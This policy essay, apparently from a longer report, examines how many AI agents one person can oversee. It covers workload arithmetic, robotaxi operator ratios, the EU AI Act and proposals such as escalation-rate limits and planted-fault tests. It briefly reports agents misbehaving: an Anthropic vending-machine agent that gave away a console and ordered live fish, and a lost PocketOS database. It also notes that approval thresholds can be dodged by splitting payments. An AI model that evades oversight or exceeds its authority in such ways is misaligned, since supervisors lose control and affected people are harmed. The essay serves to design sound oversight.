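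## How many agents should one person oversee, and who should set the limit?

The fan-out formula gives very different results for different kinds of work. A developer who reviews everything her agents write can keep about two of them busy. If strong tests do most of the checking, she may manage about twenty. If an agent is changing a live system and cannot safely wait for her, she should probably have only one. All three figures depend on assumed times, which she would have to replace with her own. Any limit on agents per person has to account for these differences, and for orchestrators that can start more agents at any moment.

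### Why a time horizon is not neglect time

A benchmark such as METR's time horizon may be too imprecise to supply the formula's neglect time. Suppose a developer used METR's lower estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours or 678 minutes, as her agents' neglect time, and spent 47 minutes on each result, as in the earlier example. The formula would give a limit of 15 agents (678 ÷ 47 + 1). With METR's higher estimate, the limit would be more than 340.

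Both answers are wrong, partly because time horizons are measured in hours of human work. An agent might finish an eight-hour job in 20 minutes and then need its supervisor.

A supervisor also needs to know how often she can rely on an agent, and a 50% time horizon describes tasks on which the agent fails half the time. Reid and colleagues instead use METR's chart for 80% success, which gives a shorter horizon for the same model. They add that reliability, meaning whether an agent succeeds consistently when it repeats a task, is often what matters.

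The horizon is also measured mainly on software tasks, which Reid and colleagues call the exception because a program can check the result. In long-term planning, nobody can tell whether a plan was the best one, and early errors compound with every later step. An agent with a horizon of many hours in software may need attention much sooner in an office job.

Neglect time ends when a person first intervenes, even if the agent later completes the task. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that people had intervened in more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

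Finally, a longer task usually produces more to review. If the developer doubles the size of an agent's job, the agent may run for 120 minutes instead of 60, but if her time also doubles, from 47 minutes to 94, her span stays at 2.3. A better model raises the span only if the agent's working time grows faster than the time she needs to brief it and check the result.

### Three kinds of work

The table uses the neglect-time formula for three jobs, then changes one assumption in each.

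| Work | Agent works alone for | Her time on each visit | Span | Changed assumption | New span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New feature, fully reviewed | 60 min | 47 min | 2.3 | Review takes 10 minutes instead of 30 | 3.2 |
| Well-tested port | 6 h | 18 min | 21 | Tests are weak, so she reads code for an hour instead of spot-checking for 10 minutes | 6.3 |
| Agent with write access to a live system | 20 min | 5 min | 5 | The agent cannot safely wait for her | 1 |

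For the feature, even reviewing three times as fast adds only about one agent. If she also keeps to the 70% workload limit, her span falls from 2.3 to 1.6.

For the port, each visit includes 5 minutes of briefing, 10 minutes of spot checks, and a one in ten chance of a problem that takes half an hour. The span of 21 agents is almost entirely due to the tests, because a developer who had to read the code could oversee fewer than a third as many. Sumner ran about 64 sessions at the peak of the Bun port, so he must have spent less time on each session than this, or his agents must have worked alone for longer.

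For the third job, suppose an agent that maintains a customer database works for 20 minutes between consequential steps, and the supervisor takes five minutes to consider each step. She can oversee five such agents if each can pause without leaving work half done. But an agent that pauses after moving half the records to a new format may leave customers unable to use the program until she replies. Each agent takes up a fifth of her time, so with two agents there is a 20% chance that she is busy with one when the other needs her. With five agents, the chance is about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). A company that accepts at most a 10% chance of such a wait can give her only one such agent.

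Interventions partway through a task matter most when the agent runs for a long time. If half of all runs need one extra 20-minute intervention, her average time per run rises by ten minutes. OpenAI found a slightly higher rate of intervention, although its tasks were not ports. The span for the port falls from 21 to 14, but the span for the feature falls only from 2.3 to 2.1, because review already takes most of her time.

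Most people supervise a mixture of work, and they can add up the shares of attention that each agent takes. An agent's share is one divided by the span for its kind of work, or about 44% for the feature, 20% for the live system and 5% for the port. A supervisor with one agent of each kind would be busy 69% of the time, just under the 70% limit, and a colleague with 14 port sessions would be about as busy. If their employer allowed everyone five agents, the first could take on two more and be badly overloaded, while the second would have to close nine sessions that she could handle.

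### Three cars for each person

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow a company to run fully autonomous taxis without a safety officer on board if it has at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. The city government must approve the arrangement, and the taxis must stay within designated areas. Taxis with less advanced automation need a safety officer in the car. Local authorities may set stricter rules.

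The officers' duties help explain the low number. Officers must know the routes and be able to take control of a vehicle in an emergency, whereas Waymo's assistants only advise a car that keeps driving. The supervisor of a live system that cannot wait may likewise have to take over at once.

Chinese companies now report much higher ratios. *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Pony.ai has gone from 20 to 30 vehicles per remote safety officer, compared with WeRide's 40. Human Progress quotes a newsletter saying that the requirement of one person for three vehicles "has since loosened", but the quoted passage names no new rule. The ministry issued its guidelines as a trial version, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had not found a final version when it translated them in October 2025. Cities may have approved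 higher ratios, or the companies may be counting a different kind of staff.

More recent Chinese rules are based on how well the cars perform. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi in Cina, arrivano le regole* describes a draft revision of the road traffic law that takes a company through five stages, from a closed track to a pilot service. A company advances according to its results, including distance driven, number of accidents and how often people had to intervene. If its cars rarely need help, one person can oversee many of them. China has also adopted a compulsory safety standard that takes effect in July 2027. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026), the self-driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver and able to carry out a safe stop.

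Even a fleet that rarely needs intervention can have many cars fail at once. TecnoAndroid reports that on 31 March 2026 a system fault in Wuhan stopped more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis simultaneously, some of them on main roads with passengers aboard. If each stopped car needs ten minutes of one person's time, a fleet with one person for every three cars would have 34 people to deal with a hundred cars, and they could finish in half an hour. With one person for every 30 cars, four people would need more than four hours. The spans in the table also depend on agents needing help at different times, but a faulty model update, or an orchestrator that has misunderstood the goal, could make a whole group of agents go wrong together.

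In 2016, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited pilots of small commercial drones to one drone at a time unless it granted a waiver, as it has for drone light shows. In August 2025, the FAA proposed separate rules for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, under which one person could oversee several. The waivers are a reasonable precedent for software agents because hundreds of drones in a light show follow one rehearsed plan, so the number of aircraft is a poor measure of the pilot's workload.

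For remote vehicle staff, Senator Markey's inquiry has been less about a ratio than about disclosure.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, detect unexpected behaviour, avoid relying on it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

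Article 14 sets no maximum number of systems per person. The only number it sets is a minimum, for high-risk systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act generally leaves companies to judge how many systems one person can oversee effectively. A company whose supervisor approved each command after three seconds would probably struggle to show that she could detect unexpected behaviour.

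These duties will not apply to many agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The high-risk category covers safety components of regulated products and uses in eight areas, such as education and the administration of justice, so it would not normally include an agent that fixes bugs in an online shop. The EU has delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

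Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the oversight provisions suit agents at all, because companies build agents to work largely without people. In their view, the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when a company starts to use it and that its risks stay fairly stable. But an agent can acquire new tools, and an orchestrator can create worker agents that nobody has assessed. A company could follow Article 14 when it installs an agent and still lose effective oversight a month later, if the same person is by then overseeing forty agents.

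### Limiting the number of agents

Lawmakers could copy the Chinese rule and set a maximum number of agents per person. Employers would understand it, and an inspector could check it quickly. A limit of three to six seems plausible, since most developers who steer their own sessions report managing that many.

AI agents are harder to count than robotaxis, which each have a number plate and carry passengers on one trip at a time. Suppose the limit is five, and a developer runs one orchestrator that directs 20 workers. If only the orchestrator counts, she can add four more and oversee 100 workers. If every worker counts, she is breaking the rule even if each worker does a tiny, well-tested job and the orchestrator handles all their questions. She could also comply by giving five agents longer task lists, but she would have just as much to review.

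Registering agents is one way to count them. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a legal register that would tie every agent to a responsible person or company. An agent that created a copy would have to register it before the copy did anything, and the copy's permissions could not exceed its own. Banks, airlines and other businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues accept that this could not stop somebody from running a freely available model on private hardware.

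A register would solve the problem of counting agents but not of measuring workload, because a hundred agents might need one decision a day or a thousand. A limit on agents therefore seems more useful as a company's own default than as a law. For example, an employer could let a developer steer three sessions herself and require a reason for more. The employer knows what the sessions do and can change the number when the work changes.

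### Limiting the decisions that nobody reviews

Another approach is to limit the consequential actions agents can take without a person's review, rather than the number of agents. The limit could be zero for actions such as deleting customer data, paying more than a certain amount or publishing something under the company's name. If a supervisor needed five minutes for each such decision and spent at most 70% of an eight-hour day on them, she could review 67 a day. Those decisions might come from one agent, or from 13 teams that each produced about five.

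This limit works well when agents copy themselves, because extra agents do not raise it. Blycha and colleagues propose a version of it. Before an agent acts, software checks the action against written rules and then allows it, denies it, forwards it or escalates it to the responsible person. The rules limit how often each agent, and the group as a whole, may escalate. If a growing group exceeds its rate, the software narrows what the agents may do, or stops them from creating more copies until the person has caught up. An agent may not approve requests from copies it created. If there is an orchestrator, the person deals only with it, but withdrawing its authority also disables every agent below it.

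Suppose the supervisor is allowed seven six-minute requests an hour, which would keep her busy 70% of the time. Seven agents that each escalate once an hour would use the whole allowance, and so would 70 agents that each escalate once every ten hours. An eighth agent that escalates hourly would trigger the restriction, so the queue of stopped sessions described earlier could not build up unnoticed.

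The weak point is deciding which actions need review. The company that writes the rules can stay under the rate by sending fewer actions for review, and it could split one €50,000 payment into fifty of €1,000 if only payments above €1,000 need approval. Total limits for a whole group of agents, which Blycha and colleagues also propose, would catch the split payments. It is harder to prevent a tired supervisor from approving everything. Their system would record who gave each approval, but they accept that it could not control how carefully that person thinks.

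Their proposal also includes software that learns from the supervisor's past decisions and could refuse actions on her behalf but not approve them. If she always approved a certain kind of action, the software could suggest a new rule for her to approve once. Her workload would shrink over time without giving the software power to widen an agent's authority. The scheme is still a design, and Blycha and colleagues list testing it in practice as an open question.

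### Requiring proof that oversight works

A regulator could also leave the number open and require a company to show that its supervisors catch mistakes. The company would plant faults, such as a false work report or a dangerous command that a safeguard stops from running, and count how many the supervisors find.

The test can be small. If a supervisor catches only 90% of planted faults, she has less than a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). So if she catches all 29, the company can be fairly confident that she catches more than 90% of faults like these. Showing with the same confidence that she catches more than 80% takes 14 in a row, and more than 95% takes 59. At one planted fault per working day, the 29-fault test takes about six weeks.

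Orchestrators are less of a problem here, because the company can plant a fault in a lowest-level worker's report and see whether the person at the top hears of it. The test has to run under normal conditions, with all the usual sessions open and at both the start and the end of the day, because the testers in Anthropic's study of approval prompts became less careful as a session went on.

Richard and colleagues agree that evidence about supervision has to come from tests with people, because supervision depends on the operator and the system together. They add that a pass would not stay valid, because a system may gain new subagents after its certification. They therefore recommend giving evidence an expiry date and making somebody responsible for the remaining uncertainty. If a developer passed the test with six agents in March, the result would be little evidence that she could supervise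 sixty in September.

A result may not carry over to another workplace either. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic trial in which its Claude model ran an office vending machine and lost money. Months later, the company tried again with better models and better oversight tools, including a second agent as "CEO", and the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. With the same arrangement at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the business lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

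Choosing the faults is also difficult. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an interview by 肖 (2026), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis makes a similar objection to how robotaxi companies try to prove that their cars are safe. He says engineers can show that tests of ordinary software cover the dangerous situations but have no such method for self-driving cars, so billions of simulated miles do not prove safety. Planted faults have the same limitation because a company can plant only the mistakes it already knows about, and its supervisors may learn to recognise those while missing new ones.

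Even so, this is the only one of the four proposals that measures whether oversight works. It would be too much trouble for a developer building a prototype, but a bank that gives agents access to payments could set aside six weeks for testing.

### Leaving the number to whoever pays

The last position is that the law should set no limit and make the company that uses the agents pay for the harm they do. The company would then have a reason to work out how many agents one person should oversee. China's draft traffic law takes a similar approach to cars. 肖 writes that if a car breaks the rules while its self-driving function is on, the manufacturer or importer is held responsible.

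A company is as liable for a thousand copies of an agent as it is for one. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They consider it an open question whether companies should face strict liability, which applies even to companies that were not careless, and whether it should cover everything done by the agents under an orchestrator.

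Liability deters a company only if victims can find out who harmed them. If an agent causes $400,000 of damage and victims can trace such damage in only one case in four, the company should expect to pay about $100,000, and it will spend too little on supervision. The Medicare incident suggests that tracing can be slow even for the company that runs the agent. A small firm may also be unable to pay for a large mistake. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability without a way to record, trace and insure what agents do would make companies reluctant to use them at all.

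Some of the damage also falls on the company itself, as it did when PocketOS lost its database. Liability to other people adds no incentive to prevent such losses, because the company already has every reason to avoid them.

### Who can set the limit

A supervisor is not in a good position to set her own limit, because idle sessions keep her from noticing that she is overloaded. Her employer can measure how long she takes to answer each request and the share of her day that requests take up. The employer could stop orchestrators from starting new work once requests have waited longer than, say, half an hour, just as Zoox takes cars off the road.

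The companies that sell agents also affect how many agents one person can oversee, through their default settings. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it changed how often agents interrupt people in many companies at once. Gardhouse and colleagues note that those who build models, those who build agents from them, and those who use the agents have unequal information. The vendor may know how often its checker misses a harmful action, but only the employer knows what an agent could damage, so the employer needs those figures from the vendor before it can choose a sensible limit.

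Regulators have the strongest case for stepping in when mistakes harm people outside the company, such as patients, bank customers or other road users. For that work, a rule could list the actions that always need a person's approval and require companies to run planted-fault tests and repeat them after major changes. A fixed limit on agents per person would soon be out of date, though it would be easier to write into law.

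No single company can set a limit when agents from different companies deal with each other. Reid and colleagues write that a company can control every agent in its own system, but must rely on shared rules when its agents enter a marketplace and on public infrastructure when they use the open internet. A supervisor with only two agents of her own may still receive hundreds of requests from other people's agents.
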